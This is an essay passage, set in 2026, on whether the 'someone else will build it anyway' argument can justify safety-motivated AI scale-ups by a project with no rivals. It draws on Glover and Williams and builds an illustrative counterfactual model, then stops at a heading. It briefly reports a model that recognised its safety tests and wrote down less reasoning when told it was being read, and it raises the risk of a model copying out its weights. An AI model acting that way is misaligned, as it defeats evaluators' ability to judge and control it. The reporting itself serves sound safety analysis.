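# Safety-motivated AI scaling in a monopoly: losing the "someone else will build it" defense

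## Scaling AI for safety, and the claim that someone else will build it anyway

AI safety research studies how to make AI systems do what their developers intend and how to keep them from causing serious harm. Much of it takes place inside the companies that build the most capable systems. One of them, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives safety research as a major reason for its existence. This reasoning depends on competition. If several developers are about to reach some level of capability, a cautious developer who gets there too seems to add little danger and may learn something that makes everyone safer. But when a project has no competitor, the dangerous capability would exist sooner only because that project chose to create it.

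### Scale-ups, and why safety researchers want them

A *scale-up* means training or running an AI system that is more capable than any existing one, usually by using more computing power. Training adjusts a model's weights, its internal numerical settings, to fit very large amounts of data. Developers then run the trained model to answer questions or carry out tasks. They can use extra computing power to train a bigger model for longer, or to let a trained model work longer on each problem and in more copies at once.

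Computing power matters so much because performance rises fairly regularly with it. *Core views on AI safety* (Anthropic, 2023) recounts that several of the company's later founders made this relation precise in 2019, in what researchers now call scaling laws. They then led the training of GPT-3, an early large language model. Most of GPT-3's improvement over its predecessor came from using about 250 times as much computing power. Developers can therefore expect a larger model to be better overall before they train it. Its particular abilities are much harder to predict, since large models also change in sudden and unpredictable ways. That uncertainty gives safety researchers a reason to study larger models, and is also part of why studying them is risky.

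A *safety-motivated scale-up* is one whose stated purpose is to learn how to make AI safe or to get AI help with that work. The definition uses the stated purpose because even a sincere project can create a danger that would not otherwise have existed.

Researchers can use such a model to study safety problems directly. Suppose they worry that a model might recognize when it is being tested, behave well during the test, and behave differently afterwards. A model too weak to recognize a test cannot fail in this way, so its good behavior is little evidence of how a stronger one would behave. Anthropic said in 2023 that many of its most serious concerns might arise only in systems near human level, and that some safety methods can't be tried properly without capable models. In debate, for example, two models argue opposite sides of a question before a judge, and researchers can't learn whether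 the method works if both models argue poorly. Anthropic also expected that if large models turned out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence of this could come only from large models.

The strength of this argument depends on what researchers can already learn from existing models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that the calls to slow AI down in 2023 made little sense at the time, because studying the risks of advanced AI on that year's models would have been like studying human psychology on bacteria. He thinks the present models are different, an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. If slowing down bought another year or two before models reached critical levels of capability, he argues, researchers could use the time to reduce the risk greatly. The bacteria comparison explains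 why researchers once needed larger models, but by Amodei's own account they now have models worth studying at length.

Some questions about large models can be studied in small ones. In 2023 Anthropic also described experiments in which researchers train a harmful trait, such as deception, into a small model that is too weak to do damage, so that they can isolate the trait and study it. Anthropic hoped to measure how such tendencies vary with model size and so anticipate them in larger models. Researchers have to decide case by case whether a safety question requires scaling up.

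The other use is as a research assistant. People can check and correct only so much of what an AI system does, and as systems improve, people may fail to notice mistakes or deception. Anthropic's answer in 2023 was to have AI systems help with supervision, so that a small amount of careful human judgment could guide a lot of automated checking. A stronger model could also write code, run experiments and look for flaws in other models. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends that a government-run AI project prepare detailed research agendas for automated systems, so that their labor goes into safety as well as capability.

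### Why the same model also adds capability

The motive for training a model does not limit what the model can do. An assistant that can read the literature, write code for an experiment and interpret the result will be useful to a safety team, and for the same reasons to a team at the same company that is trying to make the next model stronger. By September 2026 this concern was no longer hypothetical. Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI.

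Anthropic described this conflict in 2023. It wrote that it must make every effort to keep safety-motivated research from speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology, but that too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers working on systems far behind the best. It also described a long, still unsettled debate among researchers over whether developing reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, was "really" safety research, since the method makes models both better behaved and more valuable as products. Anthropic believes that it was.

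A developer can reduce the conflict by training a new model without releasing it. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and prioritized using it for safety research over releasing it. It began to deploy Claude only when the gap between Claude and the best publicly available systems had narrowed. But a developer who scales up takes on some of the risk before releasing anything. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that thieves could steal the weights of a model that only its developer uses, that the developer could misuse it, and that a sufficiently powerful model could escape human control even before its training is complete, for instance by copying its weights to outside machines.

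### Counterfactual impact and the replaceability defense

A common way to judge how much of that risk the developer has added is to estimate its counterfactual impact. An actor's *counterfactual impact* is the difference between what happens if it acts and what would have happened if it had not. The *baseline* is the course of events assumed to follow if the actor does not act.

Suppose a barman on a street with six pubs pours another pint for a customer who is already drunk. If he had refused, the customer would have drunk a pint next door ten minutes later. Measured against that baseline, the barman's counterfactual impact is that the customer drinks the pint ten minutes earlier. Now suppose the barman works in the only pub for twenty miles. If he refuses there, the customer goes home. The pint and the barman's intentions are the same as before, but the baseline has changed, so his counterfactual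 impact is now whatever harm the pint does.

A baseline is a prediction of what would have happened otherwise, so nobody can observe it, and a convenient one can make almost any act look harmless or helpful. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) is a good example of choosing a baseline carefully. In it, the research group Forethought asked whether Western projects to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across all cognitive tasks, should merge into one. A merger looks like a large gain for safety compared with an unrestrained race between companies, but Forethought pointed out that the alternative might be several well-regulated projects competing to be safer than one another. Compared with that alternative, a merger would reduce racing, but maybe not by much.

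The *replaceability defense* is the claim that an act adds little harm because someone else would have done the same thing anyway. A developer that scales up AI for safety reasons can use it to argue that if it doesn't train a system, a rival will soon train one about as capable, so training the system adds little danger. The developer can also argue that, since such a system is coming anyway, it is better for a developer who cares about safety to have one early enough to learn from it.

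Both halves of the argument appear in Anthropic's own writing. *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by its chief executive, Amodei, states the first almost word for word: "If one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast." Amodei also argued that if every company in the democratic world stopped, authoritarian states would keep going. The second half is in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the values and conduct Anthropic wants from its models. It describes Anthropic's position as a calculated bet: "if powerful AI is coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave the ground to developers who care less. This is a reason to build powerful AI only if it is coming regardless.

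Even now, not everyone accepts that someone else will build it anyway. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a critical response to Amodei's September essay, Karpf (2026) insists that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable". He argues that regulation shapes market incentives, rewarding some uses of a technology and punishing others. If he is right, what rivals would do depends partly on policy, and a developer with influence over policy cannot treat their behavior as entirely outside its control. Amodei has moved in this direction. In January he called stopping or substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable" and saw room only for a slight moderation. By September he was asking the whole industry to slow down together. The defense rests on several premises, any of which can fail on its own, but it cannot be made at all without a rival.

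### What counts as having no rival

A *sole project* is one that could stop advancing without anyone else reaching the capability in question during the relevant period. Unlike two better-known ideas of dominance, this definition depends on what others would do.

Market share does not determine whether a developer is a sole project. A company might collect nine tenths of the world's spending on AI and still not be a sole project, because a small laboratory with hardly any customers was about to train an equally capable system. A government laboratory that sold nothing could be a sole project if nobody else had the means or permission to follow it. Economists who study monopoly usually worry about prices and choice, but the concern here is whether one developer's restraint would keep a capability out of existence for a while.

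Having a lead also falls short of being the sole project. If a developer's nearest rival is six months behind, pausing would delay the capability by only six months. That delay may be quite valuable, but over any longer period someone else would build the capability anyway. The definition mentions a period because a sole project would remain the only one at the frontier even after a long wait, not just today.

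A project with no domestic competitors can still face a rival abroad. Forethought argues that China would remain in the race against a merged Western project, and might respond to the merger by speeding up.

By this definition no AI developer is a sole project in December 2026, and none looks close to being one. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), which takes its dates from the developers' announcements, lists new flagship models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI within ten days of one another, with a new model from the Chinese company Alibaba in between. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (2026) reported that the frontier had "changed hands again" that month, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on an independent index of model quality. Developers who publish their weights for anyone to download are also close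 to the frontier in at least some fields. According to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* (2026), one such model, from the Chinese company Moonshot, beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a test of financial research. One test in one field is weak evidence of general parity, but it does not suggest a monopoly.

Some observers think fewer developers are competitive. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (2026), Alberto wrote in September that Anthropic and OpenAI dominated progress at the frontier and that others would find it hard to catch up. Google's performance two months later somewhat weakens his case. Even if he is right, Anthropic and OpenAI watch each other closely, and each could still say that the other would go ahead.

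In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

### Where the question comes from

The case of a project without rivals matters even though many developers now compete at the frontier, because governments, researchers and some of those developers have proposed arrangements that would leave fewer competitors or none.

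One route to a monopoly is a single national project. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a 2024 report in which a United States congressional commission urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, and she examines what would follow if the government took direct control of development. Such a project would have a monopoly only if no foreign state could or would keep up. A single international project could come closer to a monopoly, because the states most able to compete with it would be its members.

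A treaty could produce the same situation without a shared laboratory. Suppose the states able to train frontier systems agree that none of them will go beyond a certain level unless all consent, and they can check one another's compliance. If one state then proposes a scale-up for safety research, it cannot argue that another would build the system anyway, because the states decide together whether any of them will build it. They may still have separate developers, but they act as a single developer when making this decision.

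The last of the three steps in Amodei's September essay is coordination of this kind between democratic and authoritarian governments. *Who gets to set AI's speed?* (The New Indian Express, 2026) summarizes four levels of possible agreement with China, rising from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. In the first official reactions, Alberto reported, President Trump rejected a slowdown and the Chinese side dismissed the idea as a "Cold War playbook". The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, Amodei among them, had made a more modest request for American support of an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow the frontier deliberately. If such an effort ever led to a binding agreement, it would remove the competition on which his company has based its case for building.

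A monopoly would not remove the scientific reasons for wanting a larger model. Researchers in a sole project could still suspect that the worst failures appear only at greater scale, and could still want a more capable assistant to help look for them. But they could no longer argue that a rival would build the system anyway, which leaves open the question of what could justify building it for safety.

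## The replaceability defense, premise by premise

Developers usually put the replaceability defense in one sentence: someone else will build the system anyway. That sentence can't justify a safety-motivated scale-up by itself. The full argument has five premises:

1. If we do not build this system, another developer will, and soon.
2. The other developer's version would be no safer than ours.
3. The harm of our act is only the difference it makes.
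4. Our building does not make others build faster.
5. Our safety gains are additional, meaning that nobody would make them in time without us.

If all five premises hold, building the system adds very little danger and some safety, so a developer that cares about safety has good reason to build it.

A sole project cannot make this argument, because the first premise is false of it by definition and there is no other version to compare with its own for safety. The project can truthfully say that it isn't making others build faster, but only because nobody else is building. Its safety gains may still be real. People will still disagree about whether the harm of an act is only the difference it makes, because a merger or treaty can't settle an ethical question.

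### Will another developer build it soon?

In February 2026 Anthropic wrote this prediction into version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company requires as its models grow more capable. Earlier versions included a pledge to pause development if the safeguards fell short, but version 3.0 dropped it. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company reasoned that the world may end up less safe if a careful developer stops while others carry on without strong protections. In June it again argued that unilateral slowdowns could backfire if less cautious developers kept advancing, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development if society struggles to manage the technology* (2026).

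A sole project could not use the exception for developers without a lead, since nobody is close behind it. Anthropic's reasoning therefore supports continuing only while another developer is close enough to take the lead. Anthropic made this explicit in its June report on AI systems that build their successors, warning that whoever continues while others pause "could inherit the lead" (quoted in Hahn, *Anthropic's call for AI development pause deserves attention. It also raises questions*).

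Some critics think the prediction is a pretext. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticizes the industry, accuses Anthropic in *No, Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI development* of talking about a pause it will probably never take while hinting at the "least cautious actors" to justify rushing ahead. He may be right about the motive, but a company can have a selfish reason for making a true prediction, so the prediction needs to be checked separately.

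By Amodei's rough figures, "soon" means months. In a passage of his November 2026 essay, reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), he writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. He was explaining why a six-week delay at Anthropic was a substantial sacrifice, so he had some reason to make the race sound close. But he had also described a lead of months in an earlier remark. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post very critical of Anthropic, quotes him as writing in October that the company held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

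OpenAI's pauses in 2026 offer a rough test because a leading developer stopped some of its work while its rivals continued. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) reports that OpenAI found its new model, Astra, extremely good at hacking, and paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more tests. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI again paused training its latest models in September. Days later Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October.

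The frontier kept advancing without OpenAI. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22 and Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9. OpenAI soon returned as well. *AI #195*, the November 19 issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's AI newsletter, noted that the company had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which matched Fable 5.2 on one capability index and trailed it by three points on another.

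This supports the prediction that others would carry on, but it is poor evidence that they rushed to fill a gap. Anthropic must have finished training the model it released on September 22 before OpenAI's September pause could have influenced it. OpenAI also released a successor within about two months, which is too soon to tell whether a rival was responding to the pause or keeping to its ordinary schedule. Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, even slowed part of its own work that autumn. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic disclosed in a stock-market filing on October 26 that it had recently chosen to delay training its next base model by more than a month. Anthropic attributed the delay to its own security and safety standards, and nothing shows that OpenAI's pause influenced it.

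The prediction is about what happens if one developer stops alone, but people often apply it to proposals for everyone to stop. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a dialogue on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, a supporter proposes that America and China both pause training, and the opponent keeps replying that China would race ahead while America paused. China might refuse such an agreement or cheat on it, and the supporter is eager to discuss both possibilities. But China's present behavior is no objection to the proposal, because the pause would bind China too.

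### Would the other version be any safer?

Alexander thinks careful developers should keep building if they cannot get others to stop. In his autumn 2026 essay *Against SURA*, he coined the name SURA ("stop unilaterally and raise awareness") for the view that companies, employees and countries worried about AI should stop even if everyone else carries on. He opposes making that the main strategy. He repeated in a reply quoted by Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, that his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments. His second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies.

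Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, describes Plan C, the fallback if there is no global pause. The safety-minded companies race ahead and widen their lead as much as they can. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree to pause among themselves and put all their effort into making one system safe. They release it just before the less careful companies catch up. The plan is only worth its risks if the safety-minded companies would build a safer system than the companies chasing them.

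Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, objects that anyone can reason this way. He compares Plan C with an openly nationalistic call to win the AI race and finds that, despite their different tones, both are basically the same plan, which is that powerful AI is dangerous and we are the good guys, so we should build it first. He borrows a distinction Alexander drew years earlier between logical argument, which favors whoever is right, and violence, which works equally well for both sides. Buterin thinks racing is like violence in this respect, and that in an average conflict both sides have equally good reasons to believe they are right.

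The objection shows that a developer's confidence in its own care is weak evidence, because its rivals are confident too, but it does not prove that all developers are equally careful. Developers also tend to conflate two claims. The first is that a rival's version would be no safer than their own. Every developer could truthfully say this if all the versions were equally dangerous, and it would excuse building without giving a positive reason to build. "Better us than them" requires the stronger claim that the developer's own version would be safer, and two rivals can't both be right about that.

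Outsiders also can't easily settle which version is safer. According to the 80,000 Hours account, Astra could tell it was being tested in about half of its safety tests, so its good behavior there might not have carried over to ordinary use. When testers told Astra that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote down much less of its reasoning. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. If experts can't establish whether one model is safe, a developer should be modest about claiming that its own unbuilt model would be safer than a rival's.

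Still, developers make different choices that affect the risk. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that in a world where many actors can build powerful AI, how they build it "matters enormously". His examples are how carefully a developer trains a model, how well it can look inside the model, and whether it will hold the model back when something looks wrong. How a sole project builds would matter just as much. But the project would also decide whether the system was built at all during that period, which a company with several close rivals can say it largely does not control.

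### Does only the difference count?

The claim that the harm of an act is only the difference it makes has a long history outside AI. In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, Jonathan Glover (1975) considers a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but he says, correctly, that if he turns the job down someone else will take it. Glover notes that if this excuse works, it works for almost anything, because someone will always be willing to work as a hired killer or a torturer. Yet he thinks people who judge acts by their consequences will find it very hard to refute.

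Glover was one of those people. According to *Making No Difference* (2021), Pomona College's course notes on the paper, he held that an act that truly makes no difference isn't wrong. He therefore accepted the ethical premise and set out to show how often people misjudge the difference they make.

One mistake is to treat a small difference as none. An election has what Glover called an absolute threshold. Winning by one vote is enough, and a vote that doesn't change who wins has no effect on the result. Many harms have no such cutoff. Someone who runs an electric heater during a power shortage may prolong the blackout by a hundredth of a second, which nobody will notice, but the blackout lasts longer as more people run heaters. Glover called the point at which people begin to notice such a harm a discrimination threshold.

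To show that harms below that threshold still count, Glover imagined a hundred armed bandits who raid a village and each steal a different villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. A week later they return with troubled consciences, and this time each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. No bandit has noticeably harmed any villager, but the bowls are just as empty. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total harm, a rule he called the principle of divisibility.

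Speeding up AI is more like running the heater than like voting. If a developer's new model brings a dangerous capability forward by two weeks, the developer has taken away two weeks of preparation time. It cannot dismiss that loss just because a rival would eventually have built the same capability. But the principle of divisibility does not rebut the defense when replacement is perfect. If one household switches off its heater and the house next door immediately switches on an identical one, the blackout lasts exactly as long.

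For those cases Glover looked at side effects. A scientist who refuses the weapons job can look for more useful research, which the other applicants may not want to do. His refusal may slightly lower the standing of weapons work among his colleagues, and he can campaign against it without seeming a hypocrite. Similarly, a company that builds dangerous systems while warning about them invites the response Marcus gave to Anthropic, and a company that had stopped would be harder to dismiss. Glover admitted that side effects don't always favor refusing. A scientist with no influence, a large family and no other prospect of work might do better on balance to take the job.

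Bernard Williams rejected the premise that only the difference an act makes counts. In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973) he described George, a chemist in poor health with small children, who can't find work. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The colleague points out that the research will go on anyway, and that if George refuses, the job will go to a man with no scruples, who will probably pursue it with greater zeal. If only the difference he makes counts, George should accept, because his family will be better off and the weapons will progress more slowly.

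Williams doubted this could be the right answer. He thought people are specially responsible for what they do themselves, as opposed to what others do, and that a person who must drop his deepest commitments whenever other people's plans make it useful has lost his integrity. Glover was not persuaded. He discussed another of Williams's cases, in which soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives and offer to free nineteen if a traveler called Jim shoots one. Glover argued that if Jim refuses in order to keep his hands clean, others die as a result.

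George is the closer match for a safety-minded AI developer, because such a developer also says that whoever took its place would be less careful. But suppose no other chemist would take the job, so the research would not happen without George. Williams's objection to George taking the job is as strong as before. Someone who judges an act only by the difference it makes must now object too, because by taking the job, George would bring about weapons research that would not otherwise happen.

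A person who rejects the premise that an act's harm is only the difference it makes loses no argument when rivals vanish. Whether she thought it right or wrong to build a dangerous system while others were building one, her reasons didn't depend on replacement, so she still has them. A developer that relied on the premise loses its defense, because without rivals its act adds all of the harm, at least until the time when someone else would have built the system. By its own standard, it has to answer for that harm.

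Zvi Mowshowitz is a present-day example of someone who has no replaceability defense to lose. In his reply to *Against SURA*, he describes the reasoning that it's fine to do an evil thing because someone else will do it otherwise, and writes that he fully rejects it. He allows that a person weighing pros and cons might sometimes have to do something slightly evil, so he doesn't rule out building altogether. But he refuses to count the evil as zero just because a rival would have done it.

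### Does building make others build faster?

A developer's rivals try to predict its behavior just as it predicts theirs. Glover used the term "spiral" for a process in which each person's choice changes how many others make the same choice. His example was a currency that people are abandoning. As fewer people buy it, others trust it less and stop buying it too. Someone who joins a spiral early may do much more harm than her own share of the selling suggests, though Glover warned that people can rarely tell where a spiral begins or how fast it will run.

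AI developers' forecasts about each other could be self-fulfilling. Suppose that each of two developers would stop if it thought the other more likely to stop than to build. If each puts the chance of the other building at 90 percent, both build, and if each puts it at 10 percent, both stop. Their forecasts are correct in either case. While they are building, each can point to the other as proof that someone else would build it anyway, but that is true only because both of them believe it.

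The leading companies appear to be in something like this position, since Anthropic and OpenAI have each made their caution depend partly on the other's. Anthropic's policy makes a pause depend on whether a competitor is close. 80,000 Hours reports that OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 so that it could relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones.

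The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and several founders of Anthropic. When one of these companies cites the others as a reason to continue, it is citing companies whose own scientific leaders have asked for the means to slow down. But signing a request to the government is far easier than stopping, so the signatures do not establish that any of these companies would stop if the others did.

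Amodei argues that companies also influence each other for the better. He calls Anthropic's strategy a "race to the top", in which a leading company shows that responsible practices are possible and others copy them. Zvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes Amodei's account of how this works in hiring. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Anthropic asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take more interest in the practice. Zvi likes this, but replies that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which induces others to race too. Rivals that watch Anthropic closely enough to copy its safeguards are unlikely to ignore how fast it builds.

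The objection is weaker against a rival that would build regardless of what anyone else did. Amodei believes authoritarian states are such rivals. Glover thought that a developer asking what would happen if everyone behaved as it does would be poorly guided whenever others will not in fact behave that way. In a similar case from his paper, a state facing armed enemies might disarm because the world would be better if all states did, and be destroyed because it was the only one that had. Whether a unilateral pause is as reckless depends on whether the other developers are racing because they want to lead or because they expect everyone else to race.

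A company could find out by pausing on condition that others follow. Irving (2026) argues for this in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* and says that Alexander attacked a weaker version of a unilateral pause. In Irving's version, a frontier company announces that it has stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capability experiments. It defines the pause in terms of its own teams and projects, which is much easier than writing a definition that every company can accept. It offers to adapt that definition as others join, and its staff move to safety research and products. If other companies don't pause in response, it resumes training.

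A simpler idea is to promise to stop if everyone else does. Anthropic had made roughly this pledge by June 2026, and Tech Trenches called it "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will". Under Irving's plan, the company would instead stop before it knows what the others will do. He also disputes that companies would find a conditional promise easier to make than a pause. To keep such a promise, a company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals' intentions, which companies tend not to do.

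Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, proposes the same thing for a country. On behalf of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, he argues that America should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. He would have America resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race anyway, and then as slowly as it could without losing.

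A conditional pause uses up some of the developer's lead, which the developer might have preferred to save for a pause closer to the most dangerous point. That is the main reason to prefer Plan C. The pause also has to be visible to rivals, or it can't change their expectations. Tech Trenches complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date for its delayed training run or will see the new one. Hahn adds that Anthropic admitted in its June report that AI training is far easier to conceal than missile silos. If rivals carry on without knowing that a company has paused, the company learns very little about what they would have done had they known. But a visible pause of a few weeks would at least test a prediction about rivals that developers now treat as settled.

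### Are the safety gains additional?

Even a developer that adds no danger needs to show some benefit. Anthropic's 2023 worry about falling far behind was an argument for staying near the frontier, which did not require going first. Zvi similarly thinks a company can pursue a race to the top from second place or a tie for first. If Irving is right that a company can move its staff to safety research during a pause, at least some of the benefits do not depend on training the next model.

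People also disagree about how much safety a lead can provide. In an exchange that Zvi reproduces, Alexander put the chance that a really good version of Plan C would work at 90 percent or more, though he expects a worse version in practice. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thought it extremely wild to expect one side to solve the problem with a lead of six to twelve months. Lifland's group believes that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China. None of them has measured how quickly safety research reduces risk, so these are judgments.

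All three are arguing about how to use a short lead before a rival catches up. A sole project would have no such deadline for learning whatever it hoped to learn from a larger model.

WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes the three reasons Amodei gave in November for thinking it undesirable to stop: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits of AI are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if he came to believe AI couldn't be built safely. Only the first reason depends on having a rival, so a sole project could still give the other two.

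## What a scale-up adds with rivals and without them

If a developer builds something a rival would soon have built, the harm it adds depends on how much later the rival would have built it. Estimating that delay in months, even roughly, helps show how it changes without rivals.

### The advance

The *advance* is how many months sooner a scale-up brings a capability, compared with the baseline. For the barman on the street with six pubs, it was ten minutes. An AI developer can't know when a rival would have arrived, so it has to use the expected time, the average of the possible waiting times weighted by their probabilities.

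If nobody else would ever arrive, a sole project's advance would be infinite and unusable in a calculation. The project therefore needs to compare outcomes over a planning horizon of H months. If nobody else would arrive within that time, the advance counts as H months.

The simplest way to model an uncertain arrival is to assume that a rival has the same chance of arriving in every month, however long it has already been trying. Waiting times then follow what statisticians call an exponential distribution, which a single number describes completely. That number is the mean wait, L months. The probability that no rival has arrived after t months is e^(−t/L), where e is a mathematical constant of about 2.718. A month adds to the advance only if nobody else has arrived by then, so adding up this probability over the whole period from 0 to H gives the formula:

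advance = L(1 − e^(−H/L))

If L is much shorter than H, the part in brackets is almost 1, so the advance is almost L. As L grows, the advance approaches H but never exceeds it.

This is an illustrative model, and nobody has shown that rivals arrive this way. It assumes a constant monthly chance of arrival, but a laboratory halfway through a training run is more likely to finish in three months than tomorrow. The simplification hardly matters for a close rival. Suppose H is 24 months and a rival is known to be arriving in exactly 4. The advance is then 4 months, and the formula gives 3.99. If the rival is known to be arriving in exactly 60 months, the advance is the full 24, but the formula gives 19.8, because a mean wait of 60 months still leaves about a one-in-three chance that a rival arrives within two years. The shape of the distribution matters most for distant rivals, whose plans are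 also the hardest to predict.

### One experiment with a close rival, a distant rival and no rival

Suppose a developer wants to train a larger model to find out whether it recognizes safety tests more often than existing models do. Each month by which this brings the new capability forward does 1 unit of harm, perhaps because everyone else has less time to prepare for it. The safety finding is worth a fixed 10 units. The planning horizon is 24 months.

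| Situation | Mean wait for a rival (L) | Advance in months | Harm | Safety finding | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close rival | 4 months | 4.0 | 4.0 | 10 | +6.0 |
| Distant rival | 60 months | 19.8 | 19.8 | 10 | −9.8 |
| No rival | No one arrives | 24 | 24 | 10 | −14 |

The developer trains the same model and learns the same thing in all three situations, but on balance the experiment helps when a rival is four months behind and does harm when the project has no rivals.

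The result can be negative even for a developer with rivals. The finding makes up for ten months of earlier danger, so the experiment breaks even when it brings the danger forward by that much. With this horizon, that happens when the mean wait for a rival is about eleven and a half months. For a company that expected its nearest rival to take a year, the result would be slightly negative.

The units are invented, but a developer still has to decide how many months of earlier danger it would accept in return for this finding. If it would accept only two, the experiment fails even with a rival four months behind, while if it would accept thirty, the experiment passes even with no rival, at least over a 24-month horizon.

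The choice of horizon also matters much more without rivals. Extending H from 24 months to 60 changes almost nothing when a rival is four months away, because the rival will very probably have arrived long before either date. For a sole project, the same extension lowers the net result from −14 to −50, while shortening H to six months raises it to +4. A sole project could make nearly any experiment look acceptable by setting H to six months, which amounts to assuming that the capability would have appeared by then without it. The project needs a reason for its horizon that doesn't depend on the result it wants.

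### When someone else would also have made the finding

In the first row of the table, the developer discounts the harm because a rival would soon have caused it anyway, yet it counts the finding in full. This seems inconsistent, because a rival with an equally capable model could often run the same experiment. For example, the outside testers who found that OpenAI's Astra recognized about half of its safety tests might have learned something similar from another company's model of the same strength.

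Suppose the finding is replaceable too, and is worth v units for each month that it comes earlier. Its value is then v times the advance, and the harm is still 1 times the advance, which gives:

net result = (v − 1) × advance

The advance is always positive, so the sign of the net depends only on v. If v is 1.5, the net is +2 with the close rival, +9.9 with the distant rival and +12 with none. If v is 0.5, the same numbers are negative. Losing every rival makes the net six times as large as with the close one, but it doesn't make a good experiment bad.

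The replaceability defense can therefore justify an otherwise harmful scale-up only if the developer counts the safety gain in full and discounts the harm from added capabilities. This is sometimes right, because a careless rival might build the same model without running the experiment, or run it and keep the result secret. A safety-minded developer with such rivals can reasonably claim that some of its findings would not otherwise have been published. It still has to show which ones, because people who argue that rivals will build the model anyway often assume, without saying so, that those rivals will learn nothing from it.

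Most findings probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose 5 units of the finding's value would never have existed without this developer, and the rest is replaceable and worth 0.5 units a month. The net result is then about +3 with the close rival, −4.9 with the distant one and −7 with none. The sign still changes, but the stakes are half as large as in the original example.

Competition can also make a finding more valuable. If a developer discovers a dangerous flaw four months before its rival finishes a similar model, the rival may have time to fix it. A sole project's finding can protect people only from its own system and from whatever anyone builds later, and the project could have avoided some of that danger by waiting. The table's full 10 units for the sole project may therefore be too high. But a sole project doesn't have to hide its results from rivals or rush to launch, so it may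 make better use of what it learns.

The benefits of AI have to be counted the same way as the harms. If a new model helps researchers find a medicine, a developer with a rival four months behind can take credit for about four months of earlier treatment. Amodei gave the great benefits of AI as one of his reasons for not stopping, but a company that discounts its harms because others are close behind has to discount its benefits too. A sole project has to count both in full. If each month of earlier capability did more good than harm, losing its rivals would strengthen a developer's case for scaling up.

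### Full impact compared with what?

In the example, the sole project's full impact is 24 months of harm because the comparison is with not scaling for 24 months. A sole project usually has other options. It could wait six months and then train the same model. The capability would then exist 18 months early instead of 24, and if the finding lost no value by coming later, the net result would improve from −14 to −8. The project could also train a smaller model that answered only part of the question.

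Comparing a scale-up only with not scaling can make it look better than it is. Suppose the finding is worth 30 units, so the full-sized model comes out at +6 for a sole project. A smaller model might do a quarter of the harm each month and still yield 20 units of the finding, for a net of +14. The full-sized model would then be the wrong choice, even though it is better than doing nothing. A company in a race could also build the smaller model, but it can say that a rival will build the larger one anyway, which makes choosing the smaller one look pointless.

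A sole project can still change its plans, so its plan to build a model next year is a poor baseline for judging what the scale-up adds.

Full impact also doesn't mean sole responsibility. If a thief steals the sole project's model and uses it to attack a hospital, the attack required both the project and the thief, so each had full counterfactual impact. Counterfactual impacts don't have to add up to 100 percent, and the thief's impact doesn't reduce the project's.

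### Accidents that happen once

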